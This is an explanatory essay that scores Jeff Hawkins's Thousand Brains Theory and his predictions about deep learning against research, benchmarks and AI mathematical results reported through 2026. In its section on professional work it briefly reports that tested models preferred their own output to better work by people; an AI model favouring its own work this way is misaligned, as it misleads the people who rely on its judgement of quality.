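# Jeff Hawkins on deep learning and large language models, and the Thousand Brains Project

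## Hawkins's theory and his dated claims about deep learning

Jeff Hawkins is an American engineer and entrepreneur. According to the host in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, he co-founded Palm and Handspring and designed the PalmPilot organiser and the Treo, one of the first smartphones. His interest in brains predates both companies and, according to Dementia Researcher, goes back to a 1979 article by the biologist Francis Crick. In 2005 he founded Numenta, a research company in California. His 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, presents the Thousand Brains Theory, an account of how the neocortex learns. The neocortex is the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and perception, language and planning depend on it.

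Between 2019 and 2024 Hawkins used this theory to argue that deep learning systems would not become intelligent just by getting larger. Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting the weights of their connections to reduce error. Its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, and now usually train them further on tasks. Hawkins objects that such systems do not learn by moving and do not store what they learn in the form he believes brains use. His examples changed with the field, from image classifiers in 2019 to transformers, the network design that large language models share, by 2024.

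### The coffee cup

Hawkins described the theory's origin in *Jeff Hawkins* (2019), the first of his two long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He was holding a coffee cup with his index finger on its side and was about to move the finger to the rim. He noticed that he already expected a particular feeling there, and asked what a brain would need in order to have that expectation.

To predict what a fingertip will feel as it moves over a cup, the brain needs to have recognised the cup, and it needs a model of the cup and the fingertip's present location on it. From that location and the planned movement, it can work out where the fingertip will be next and look up in the model what is there. The location has to be relative to the cup rather than the room, because the cup's parts keep the same arrangement when someone tilts it or carries it next door. Hawkins calls the coordinate system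 this requires a reference frame. It is attached to an object, and the object's parts have locations in it. He compares it to design software, in which an engineer gives a cup a set of axes and records each feature at a point. Any patch of skin could touch the cup, so every patch needs its own frame, and he extends the argument to every patch of the retina.

He adds that the brain's reference frames, unlike the x, y and z axes of a drawing program, have no origin. Given a point and a movement, they yield the next point. Neuroscientists had already found neurons that work this way, called grid cells, in an older part of the brain, where they track an animal's position in its surroundings. Hawkins guesses that evolution made this navigation machinery more compact and general and copied it across the neocortex. He did not think the account was complete. A finger can touch the same spot on a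 rim at several angles, and he said in 2019 that how neurons combine location with orientation was "a tricky problem".

Hawkins is right to deduce that anything that correctly predicts the feel of a cup in any position must compute something equivalent to location on the cup. This does not imply that the location is stored in an explicit map, and Hawkins relies on the biology for that step.

### Columns and voting

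He is referring to the uniformity of the neocortex, a sheet about the size of a dinner napkin and two and a half millimetres thick that looks much the same everywhere under the microscope. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it works on one principle, and that a visual area differs from an auditory one mainly because its input comes from the eyes. Hawkins takes the repeated unit to be the cortical column, which covers roughly a square millimetre, and estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 of them.

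In the older view, which Hawkins likens to a deep learning network, the cortex extracts simple features from sensory input, then features of those features, until a whole object emerges at the top. In the Thousand Brains Theory, each column learns complete models of objects by itself through sensorimotor learning, which depends on moving its sensor. A column that receives input from a fingertip learns almost nothing about a cup if the finger stays still, but as the finger moves over the cup, the column can record what is felt at each location until it has learned the whole shape. The brain therefore has thousands of models of the cup, some built from touch and some from sight.

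Voting explains how so many models yield one perception. Suppose that after one touch, one column has narrowed the object to a coffee cup, a soda can or a water bottle, and another to a coffee cup, a telephone or a camera. The columns share these candidates through long-range connections and settle on the cup, the only one they have in common. Hawkins says the columns exchange sets of possibilities, not lists of probabilities. Voting also explains why people need several movements to recognise an object with one finger or through a straw, but recognise it at once with a whole hand or an open eye, which lets many columns vote together.

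In his second interview with Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*, 2021), Hawkins called the idea of the brain as a distributed modelling system uncontroversial, but said of the independence of each column, "I could be wrong about that." The thousand models of a cup might turn out to be partial. He also said that cells resembling grid cells should turn up in every column, a prediction that could fail, and that evidence for it was beginning to appear. Fridman had opened the 2019 interview by noting that critics found the empirical support thin.

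### From cups to ideas

Hawkins extends his theory from objects to abstract thought. The regions of the neocortex that handle language and mathematics look almost the same as those that handle touch. If Mountcastle was right, they too must use reference frames, and thinking is a kind of movement through those frames. Hawkins describes even a mathematical proof as a path between places. He also cites two findings as support. People remember arbitrary lists better when they imagine placing each item in a room of a familiar house and then walking through the house. And when researchers scanned people who were thinking about birds with necks and legs of various lengths, they found activity like that of grid cells.

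The theory is less well supported for abstract concepts than for physical objects such as cups. Neck length and leg length are quantities, so they can easily serve as the axes of a map. Hawkins told Fridman in 2021 that history and democracy also sit in reference frames, but it is much harder to say what the axes would be. In 2019 he said he was confident of the idea but did not completely understand it. The idea still matters for his case against language models, because most of what they handle is closer to abstract concepts like democracy than to physical objects.

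### What he said, and when

In 2019, Fridman brought up *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that simple general methods with ever more computing power have beaten clever designs in the long run. He asked whether much larger networks of simple artificial neurons would begin to show what we see in the brain. "No, I don't think so," Hawkins replied. "We can do bigger problems of the same type." Hawkins allowed that scaling described the recent past well and might describe the near future. He was thinking of convolutional networks, the image classifiers of the day, which he thought differed from much older ones mainly in size and in the amount of labelled data.

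His reasons concerned how real neurons differ from artificial ones. A standard artificial neuron, or point neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and responds to the total. A real neuron has thousands of synapses, the contacts through which other neurons signal to it. According to Hawkins, about 95 percent of them are too far from the cell body to make it fire. But when roughly ten to twenty neighbouring synapses on a distant branch are active together, they set off a local spike that brings the cell closer to firing. Hawkins interprets this primed state as a prediction. If the expected input arrives, the primed cell fires slightly early and silences its neighbours, leaving a smaller, more specific pattern of activity. He said of these predictive neurons, "I don't think you can build intelligence without them."

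He considered sparse activity equally important. At any moment, perhaps 2 percent of the neurons in a group are active, say 200 out of 10,000. Two random patterns of that size share on average only 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 cells, so noise that flips a handful of cells will hardly ever turn one pattern into another. Numenta was already adding sparsity to convolutional networks and reported that this made them harder to fool.

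Hawkins qualified these claims in two ways. He began his remarks on deep learning with "I'm not an expert in this field", adding that he was somewhat knowledgeable. When Fridman summed up his position as the view that artificial neural networks could not achieve anything like intelligence, Hawkins corrected him, saying, "Well, not in the current form." He was sure that some later form could.

In the same conversation, Hawkins gave his fullest statement on continual learning, which means learning new things one after another without losing the old ones. He said that brains learn and recognise at the same time, while artificial networks are trained first and then used. In his account, a neuron learns by growing new synapses on one small stretch of a branch, which leaves everything it learned elsewhere intact. He called separating training from use a big problem for AI, "at least for many applications,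 not for all". Asked how far off machine intelligence was, he answered "under 20 year time frame", provided he could win over other researchers within five years.

**2021.** Hawkins opened the part of his book on machine intelligence with a chapter entitled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". A magazine interview from that March, reposted by the forum member TruckElectric (2021), was headlined, in quotation marks, "We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain". In the second Fridman interview, Hawkins defined intelligence as "the ability to learn a model of the world", including what things are like, where they are relative to one another and how they behave. This is close to what AI researchers call a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and behave that a system can use for prediction and planning. Hawkins said of his model that "you have to learn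 it through movement". A moment later he granted that people obviously learn things from books, but gave the example of a new house, which a person learns by walking from room to room.

When Fridman compared copying columns to stacking layers in transformers, Hawkins disagreed. He said that a deep network also repeats an element, but that this element does nothing without the whole network, whereas each column is a complete learning system. He then said that his company knew enough to build the equivalent, that engineering problems remained, and that the work would take "a few years, optimistically", rather than decades.

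Hawkins commented most plainly on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, in an undated interview with Sima for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. The interview, *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, is probably from 2023. "Chatbots only know the statistics of text," he said. He argued that ChatGPT would "forever be limited" because it could neither move about nor act on things. Such programs would get better at mimicking language, he said, but would not understand the world as people do, because people store knowledge in reference frames that reflect the world's three-dimensional structure. He discussed ChatGPT and GPT models in general but did not name GPT-4. He was not hostile to these models, and Numenta was selling technology to make language models cheaper to run.

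Other people's words from this period have been attributed to Hawkins. In *Today’s cutting-edge artificial intelligence is based on neuroscience* (August 2023), Numenta's chief executive, Subutai Ahmad, wrote that an AI model which makes a mistake will repeat it until someone retrains it on fresh data. This is a stronger criticism on continual learning than Hawkins made in 2019. In a forum thread, *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, a reader tried to trace a remark that language models would not reach general intelligence because they use so much energy. Nobody in the thread found it, and the closest passage they found was one in which Hawkins speaks warmly of cutting the models' energy use.

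**2024.** In June, *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (Quach, 2024) reported on the foundation's grant for the Thousand Brains Project, the open-source effort to build AI on Hawkins's theory. "There's pent up demand for something outside of transformers," Hawkins told Quach. He said he would have built brain-based AI decades earlier if he had known how, and added, "Now I do." The article's statement that language models "aren't inherently intelligent" is Quach's own opinion. In November, the Lifeboat Foundation (2024) reposted lines from a new essay in which Hawkins wrote, "with certainty", that "brains work on completely different principles than deep learning". The accompanying text, apparently also from the essay, predicts that a brain-based approach will replace deep learning as the central technology of AI. In 2019, Hawkins had hoped that machine learning researchers would start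 "a little project on the side".

### Five claims to score

These statements reduce to five claims. Some are much easier to test than others.

1. **Scaling will not produce intelligence (2019).** It would count against Hawkins if networks of ordinary point neurons, made larger and trained on more, came to do kinds of things that smaller ones could not do at all, such as solving problems that nobody had solved before. It would count for him if growth brought only better scores on familiar tasks. The trouble is the phrase "of the same type", which has no stated boundary. Developers have also added new kinds of training since 2019, so a scorer has to decide how much of any success is due to size. The fairest course is to hold him to the ingredients he named as missing, predictive neurons and sparse activity, and ask whether systems got far without them.

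2. **Language models have no world model, for want of reference frames (about 2023).** This joins several of his remarks together; in the Jiemian interview he spoke of statistics and understanding and did not use the term "world model". Evidence against it would be a representation of layout or of changing circumstances inside a language model, together with proof that altering the representation alters the model's answers. Evidence for it would be steady failure on arrangements that no training text describes. The claim has an escape route in the words "as we do". A model could represent the world by some means unlike grid cells, and then the first half of the claim would be false while the second half stood.

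3. **A world model must be learned through movement (2021).** The test is a system that learns only from a fixed collection of text, pictures or video, with no actions of its own. If it can say what a viewer would find after moving to a new position in an unfamiliar scene, the claim is in difficulty. If such systems fail and similar ones succeed once they can act, the claim gains. His concession about books already weakens the word "must", and since he also accepts virtual movement, the claim could stretch to cover a great deal of ordinary software.

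4. **Intelligence needs continual learning, which deep learning lacks (2019).** There are two assertions here. To test the lack, give a model in use a series of new facts and skills and measure how fast it picks up each one and how much of the earlier material survives. To test the need, look for a system that learns nothing lasting after training and still does work that plainly takes intelligence. A scorer must first settle whether notes that a model keeps in files, or material it reads in a long prompt, count as learning when the weights stay fixed. Hawkins's "not for all" softens the second assertion considerably.

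5. **Brain-based AI could be built within "a few years, optimistically" (2021).** This is the only claim of the five with something like a deadline, and a generous reading puts it at about the end of 2026. A working system that learns objects by moving a sensor, stores them in reference frames and reaches agreement by voting would count for it, and the absence of one would count against it. What he meant to build is less clear than when. Fridman had asked about engineering common sense, and Hawkins answered about building the equivalent of cortical columns. A machine that recognises cups would satisfy the narrow reading and fall far short of the broad one. "Optimistically" also makes this a best case, so a miss should cost him less than a flat prediction would.

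## The 2019 claim that scaling would not produce intelligence

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman raised an essay that had only just appeared. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) attributes the success of general methods to the steadily falling cost of computing power. Hawkins first asked whether Sutton meant this as a criticism or as advice. Fridman said it was advice, though hard to take, since it dismissed most of what researchers enjoy doing. When asked only about adding more point neurons, Hawkins said he did not think scaling could reach "the kind of things I know the brain can do".

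Sutton's second point, which Fridman did not bring up, bears more directly on Hawkins. *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduces a passage in which Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build in only methods that can discover such things. A reference frame attached to an object is a simple way to think about space and objects. So the two men disagreed about built-in structure as well as size. Sutton expected a general learner to find whatever structure it needed, while Hawkins expected that someone would have to take the structure from the brain and put it in.

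### Proof as a path

Testing the claim requires a task that Hawkins himself attributed to the brain rather than to deep learning, and he gave Fridman a good example in the same conversation, which was proving a conjecture, a statement you believe but have not proved. You know some things to be true and suspect that the proof must pass through certain intermediate results. Hawkins believes that the brain gives each of these equations a location in a mathematical reference frame. Multiplying, dividing or applying a transform moves you from one location to another, much as a finger moves from the side of a cup to its rim. A proof is a path from what you know to what you want to prove, and if you can reach the intermediate results, "your map is pretty good". In his account, much of the work on a hard problem is designing the right frame and choosing which movements to make in it.

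He guessed that mathematics might need more than three dimensions, but he did not see that as an obstacle. Two of his colleagues and a collaborator at MIT had just argued that grid cells can represent a space with any number of dimensions. The brain-scan evidence he cited came from people thinking about birds rather than theorems, so his account of proof is mostly conjecture. Still, it leaves little doubt that he thought proving things was real work for the cortex. Later in the interview he named "super mathematicians" among the things that truly intelligent machines would make possible. If a network of point neurons settled an important open problem, it would be doing something he thought scaling could not achieve.

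### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, posted a proof of this kind. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1930s.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that send each vector in a space to another vector while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every such operator T has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector v that T multiplies by a number, so that Tv = λv. The line through v is then an invariant subspace, because T sends every point on the line to a point on the same line. Mathematicians use these subspaces to break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

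An operator on an infinite-dimensional space can have no eigenvectors. One example acts on ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) for which |x₁|² + |x₂|² + … is finite. It shifts every list one place along, to (0, x₁, x₂, …). This operator still has an invariant subspace, the set of lists that begin with 0, because it sends each of them to another list that begins with 0. The problem is whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. An operator is bounded if it cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains the limits of its convergent sequences. An answer for ℓ² would apply to all separable infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert spaces, because they all have the same structure.

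The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*. Aronszajn and Smith showed in 1954 that compact operators, which behave in some ways like finite-dimensional ones, have non-trivial invariant subspaces. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to non-trivial operators that commute with a compact one. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such subspaces in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but the Hilbert space case remained open. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a positive answer for Hilbert spaces in 2013, but withdrew their paper when they could not fix a gap found within days. Ten years later Enflo posted a 13-page paper that also argued for a positive answer, which Brownlowe (2023)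 introduced to general readers in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*.

The answer is no. An internal research version of Claude found the argument on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. That result dealt with hyperinvariant subspaces, which are mapped into themselves by every operator that commutes with T. Ruling these out is easier, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones.

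Claude kept the idea of building an operator from blocks but changed how the blocks fit together. OpenAI had separated them with projections that commute with the operator T. This cannot work for the harder problem, because the range of any such projection P is invariant: if Px = x, then P(Tx) = T(Px) = Tx. Claude instead coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations. According to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, the model began in finite dimensions, added blocks, adjusted how they interacted and only then passed to infinitely many dimensions. The final operator is the limit of a sequence of operators. Each one extends a nilpotent operator (one that sends every vector to zero if applied enough times) on a larger finite-dimensional space than the last. The five-page proof shows that assuming the limit has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.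 The paper lists Claude as its only author.

Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The company also released a version in Lean that has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean is a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Two outside programs, con-leche and con-ron, also accepted the main theorems.

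A formal proof can prove the wrong statement, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras pointed out that no machine had compared the statement in Lean with the one in the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addressed this. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files, ran it through three checkers and expanded every definition in the formal statement, confirming that it concerns Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, and Lean correctly rejected the altered version. The theorem is false without that requirement, because for any nonzero x the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace that is never the whole space.

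The work matches Hawkins's description of proof quite closely. It went from a known starting place through a series of intermediate constructions to a destination, and the decisive step was a new way of arranging the material. The destination was less certain than in his example, because several experts had argued for the opposite answer.

### Breadth

A run of results is stronger evidence than one proof, which might be luck. The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge resolved working with internal Claude models. Fewer than 32 were resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025, with at most four in any one year. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the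 AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the models do not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples.

After OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, some mathematicians found the work inventive. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that two of the solutions were "deeply creative". Both used a technique of Sauer's, which replaces a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, and applied it to problems that "could not be farther apart". This comes close to what Hawkins meant by designing the right frame for a problem. The technique was borrowed, but Sauer had begun by remarking that mathematicians, too, have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credited all 372 papers with "clever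 new ideas", though he knew of no direct practical use for any of them.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each with a definite answer. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3, and several answers first marked wrong exposed errors in the human solutions.

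Hawkins might object to all such tests. He complained in 2019 that the field's benchmarks were "the tests that they want", chosen to suit existing methods. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because its designers built it around unfamiliar interactive puzzles that models could not solve. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

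### More than size

A defender of Hawkins can reply that adding neurons alone did not produce today's models. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, run programs, look things up and sometimes operate in large groups. Nobody knows how far scaling up the 2019 methods would have gone without these additions, so Hawkins may have been right on the narrow question Fridman asked him.

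Teams of agents explain the least. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The results therefore can't have come from the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

Written reasoning provides a stronger defense of Hawkins's claim. In 2019 he rejected what he called flash inference, in which a system receives one input and returns one answer. He said an intelligent system had to move, sense and move again, and that a mathematical AI might do this in "mathematical spaces". A model that writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and takes the next step is much closer to this than an image classifier is, and Hawkins deserves some credit for that. But developers did not give these models a reference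 frame to move through, and whether networks form one on their own is a separate question.

He had also named predictive neurons and sparse activity as what was missing. He told Fridman that real synapses are too unreliable to hold even one digit of precision, whereas artificial networks depend on finely adjusted weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to adjust them, sends an error signal backwards through the network, which he said "really can't happen in brains".

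AI companies do not publish the full designs of their newest models, but the leading language models with public designs still consist of point neurons trained by backpropagation, with nothing like Hawkins's predictive dendrites. The transformer itself dates from 2017, two years before the interview. Sparsity is a partial exception, since many recent models send each piece of text through only a fraction of their weights. Developers do this mainly to save computation, and the arrangement is much coarser than 200 active neurons scattered among 10,000.

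The additions, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, also fit Sutton's argument better than Hawkins's. Both are general ways of turning more computation into better results, and neither depends on a theory of the cortex. The 2026 results count heavily against Hawkins if "scaling" means Sutton's whole approach, but they leave the question open if it means only larger networks.

### What still counts for him

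The models fail often, even in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The fully solved problems were about 6 percent of all those it gave the model.

The performance of models on ordinary professional work is better evidence for Hawkins's claim. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports hand-graded tests of six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their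 first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These results fit Hawkins's suspicion that benchmarks don't measure something important. They do not support his diagnosis, because nothing links poor judgement about a research finding to the lack of dendrites. Most people would also fail to meet the standard of a specialist research group, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

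### Verdict on the claim

The claim has failed as a forecast of capability. Networks without Hawkins's predictive neurons, and with at most a crude form of sparsity, have settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. They did so through the kind of work he had used to illustrate cortical thought. Epoch found real gaps in the systems' work, but these systems already do far more than he allowed for.

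Hawkins's answer to the separate question of whether these systems deserve the word "intelligence" still stands. He told Fridman that intelligence is "not just some capabilities". He said that a one-chip computer and a large server are both computers because they work on the same principles, and that he wanted to define intelligence in the same way, so that a dog would qualify. If those principles are the cortex's, a small machine that learned cups the way a cortical column does could count as intelligent, while a theorem-prover built on other principles would not. Because this definition depends on how a system works rather than on what it can do, a machine could not refute it by proving a hard theorem, but nobody could have used it in 2019 to predict what larger networks would be able to do.

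## The claim that language models lack a world model because they do not learn by moving

Hawkins told Sima that a chatbot "can only play back text based on what humans have written". On this view, a language model holds a very large record of which words follow which, but no representation of the things the words describe. A long enough list of correlations would also produce right answers, so researchers test this view by looking inside the network rather than relying on its answers alone.

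As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers first train a probe, a small separate program that uses these numbers to estimate some quantity, such as the colour of the disc on one square of a game board. If the probe is accurate on inputs it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. The network may still not use it, so the researchers then carry out an intervention. They alter the activations until the probe gives a different estimate, let the network continue, and check whether its output changes to match.

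### A game board and a line of text

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. They trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a bare list of squares, with no rules and no hint that the squares formed a board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, against 93 percent before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers retrained it without any game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent, which is hard to explain as memorisation.

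A simple linear probe misread at least a fifth of the squares. A slightly more complex probe had an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe read, say, a white disc as black, and could steer the network towards moves that were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later described linear representations in the same network, so the first probe's poor result did not mean that the network lacked them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

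The Othello network was tiny and did one thing. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published online in October 2025. They examined how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as many old emails and court rulings. The model receives no image of the page, only one number for each word or piece of a word. From these numbers it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width and determine whether the next word will fit.

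The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and at every width Haiku placed the breaks correctly by the third line. A linear probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also found ten features that each respond to one stretch of the line, such as characters 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They compare these to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Other features respond to the distance from the end of the line, as an animal's boundary cells respond to the distance from a wall. When the researchers swapped in the activations for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Deleting the part of the activations that holds the count damaged the prediction of line breaks and little else.

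A line of text is a very simple reference frame. It has one dimension, each word moves the model along it by a certain amount, and the model tracks its position. It has an origin, the start of the line, which Hawkins says the brain's frames lack. But the frame arose from training on text, without anyone designing it. James Whittington and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that transformers with a suitable way of encoding position closely resemble existing models of the hippocampus, the older brain region known for its place cells.

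### The taxi that lost its place

The best-known evidence that language models lack a world model comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which they reduced to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks chose a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time and could often find the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When the researchers forced detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

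Vafa and colleagues also explained why a high rate of legal moves proves little. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are seldom full. A stricter test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. Othello networks also fell well short of a true model of the game on tests of this sort. This makes the 0.01 percent figure weaker evidence of a world model, but it does not weaken the evidence from probes and interventions.

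In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues published *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which describes a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet, the forces did not obey Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

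Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the taxi network that had learned from random walks and found a faithful map. Their probes identified 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they edited the network's encoded position to place the taxi beside its destination, the taxi turned towards the destination. In another test they inserted the code for one intersection, fed in a move, and recorded which intersection's code grew most. The correct intersection's code grew most for 76.6 percent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 percent. Hawkins says grid cells also work out the next location from a location and a movement.

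The failures had a different cause. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their codes overlap. Training rides typically started nine moves from their goal, while the test rides started about 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the codes for other intersections interfere, and the network picks a turn that would be legal at another intersection. This happened on 8.5 percent of the long rides and on 25.6 percent of those with forced detours. Strengthening the position signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely. So the network had a good map and sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, which is a real weakness but not the one Vafa and colleagues had inferred. The network groups intersections mainly by which turns are legal there and only weakly by where they lie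 in the city, which is also not quite the layout Hawkins would expect.

The reanalysis leaves the orbit result untouched. A network can represent where things are without having found the law that moves them.

### Turning objects over

Hawkins's theory is about solid objects, and language models looked very weak at handling these until recently. *Do Vision-Language Models Rotate in Mind?*, submitted to a 2026 conference, reports a test in which people and models saw an object made of 10 to 20 joined cubes, read a description of two rotations, and chose the result from four pictures. People were right 89.4 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, was right 29.8 percent of the time, and guessing would have given 25 percent. Its score rose to 54.9 percent when it saw the object before and after and had to name the rotations, a version that people found harder. This suggests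 that the models could recognise a rotation but not carry one out.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to models in late 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a jump in spatial reasoning with GPT-6 Astra, which built three-dimensional models of a house and a car's transmission in design software, the kind of software Hawkins uses to explain reference frames. On RoboColiseum, a simulated robotics benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 percent overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. General models beat specialised robot-control programs on its tests of spatial understanding. These tests differ from the rotation test, but a model that could not work out where an object ends up after a move would struggle with them.

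### A dilemma for the theory

Given these findings, Hawkins can no longer argue that deep learning must fail because it lacks reference frames. If trained networks form reference frames unaided, as the Manhattan network seems to have done, then he may well be right that intelligence needs them, and the studies even give him some support, but he was wrong that deep learning lacks them. If a map grouped by legal turns is too unlike grid cells to count as a reference frame, then networks can find their way around a city and follow a game without reference frames, so those abilities do not require them.

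The dilemma applies only to things that networks can do. Where they fail, Hawkins can still blame missing reference frames, though he would need to show that this is the cause. He can also argue that building in reference frames makes learning faster. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) defines them as "explicit coordinate systems" and proposes building them in, partly so that a system can learn the structure of the world quickly. The Othello network needed 20 million games to find a board that a child sees at a glance. That is a good argument for building the structure in, but it concerns how quickly a system learns, while Hawkins's remarks about chatbots concerned what they could ever understand.

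Claim 2 is therefore wrong that language models lack a world model. They do more than store the statistics of text, and the interventions show that some of what they represent guides their answers. Hawkins's statement that chatbots do not understand the world "as we do" is better supported, because the known maps are partial and can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and none of these studies found a three-dimensional frame attached to an object like a cup.

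### Movement without a body

The taxi network learned from strings of compass directions and never moved through the city. In the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hawkins gave the example of a new house and said you would not want to "just sit down and read some description of it". The network learned the layout of a city from little more than a description. One can reply that the directions were a record of movement, so the network learned from movement secondhand. That is a fair point, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the learner itself has to move.

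Hawkins had also already loosened the condition by telling Fridman that the sensor and its movements could be virtual. He gave the example of a program that "samples information on the internet and moves by following links", which he called "a sensory motor system". AI agents now do this when they read a page, choose a link, read what appears and choose again. Williams mentions a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra navigated the Texas motor vehicle department's website.

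These agents meet Hawkins's condition only when they learn as they move. They do so during reinforcement learning, when the results of their actions change their weights. In ordinary use they move, but their weights stay the same. Most of their general knowledge also comes from text that they did not go out and find. Clay and colleagues object to the growing practice of starting with a model trained on internet text and media and treating movement as a sub-problem. They want interaction with an environment to be the foundation of everything else a system learns. The two approaches can be compared in robots.

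### Language models in control of robots

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from November in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and then ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did far worse at household chores. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

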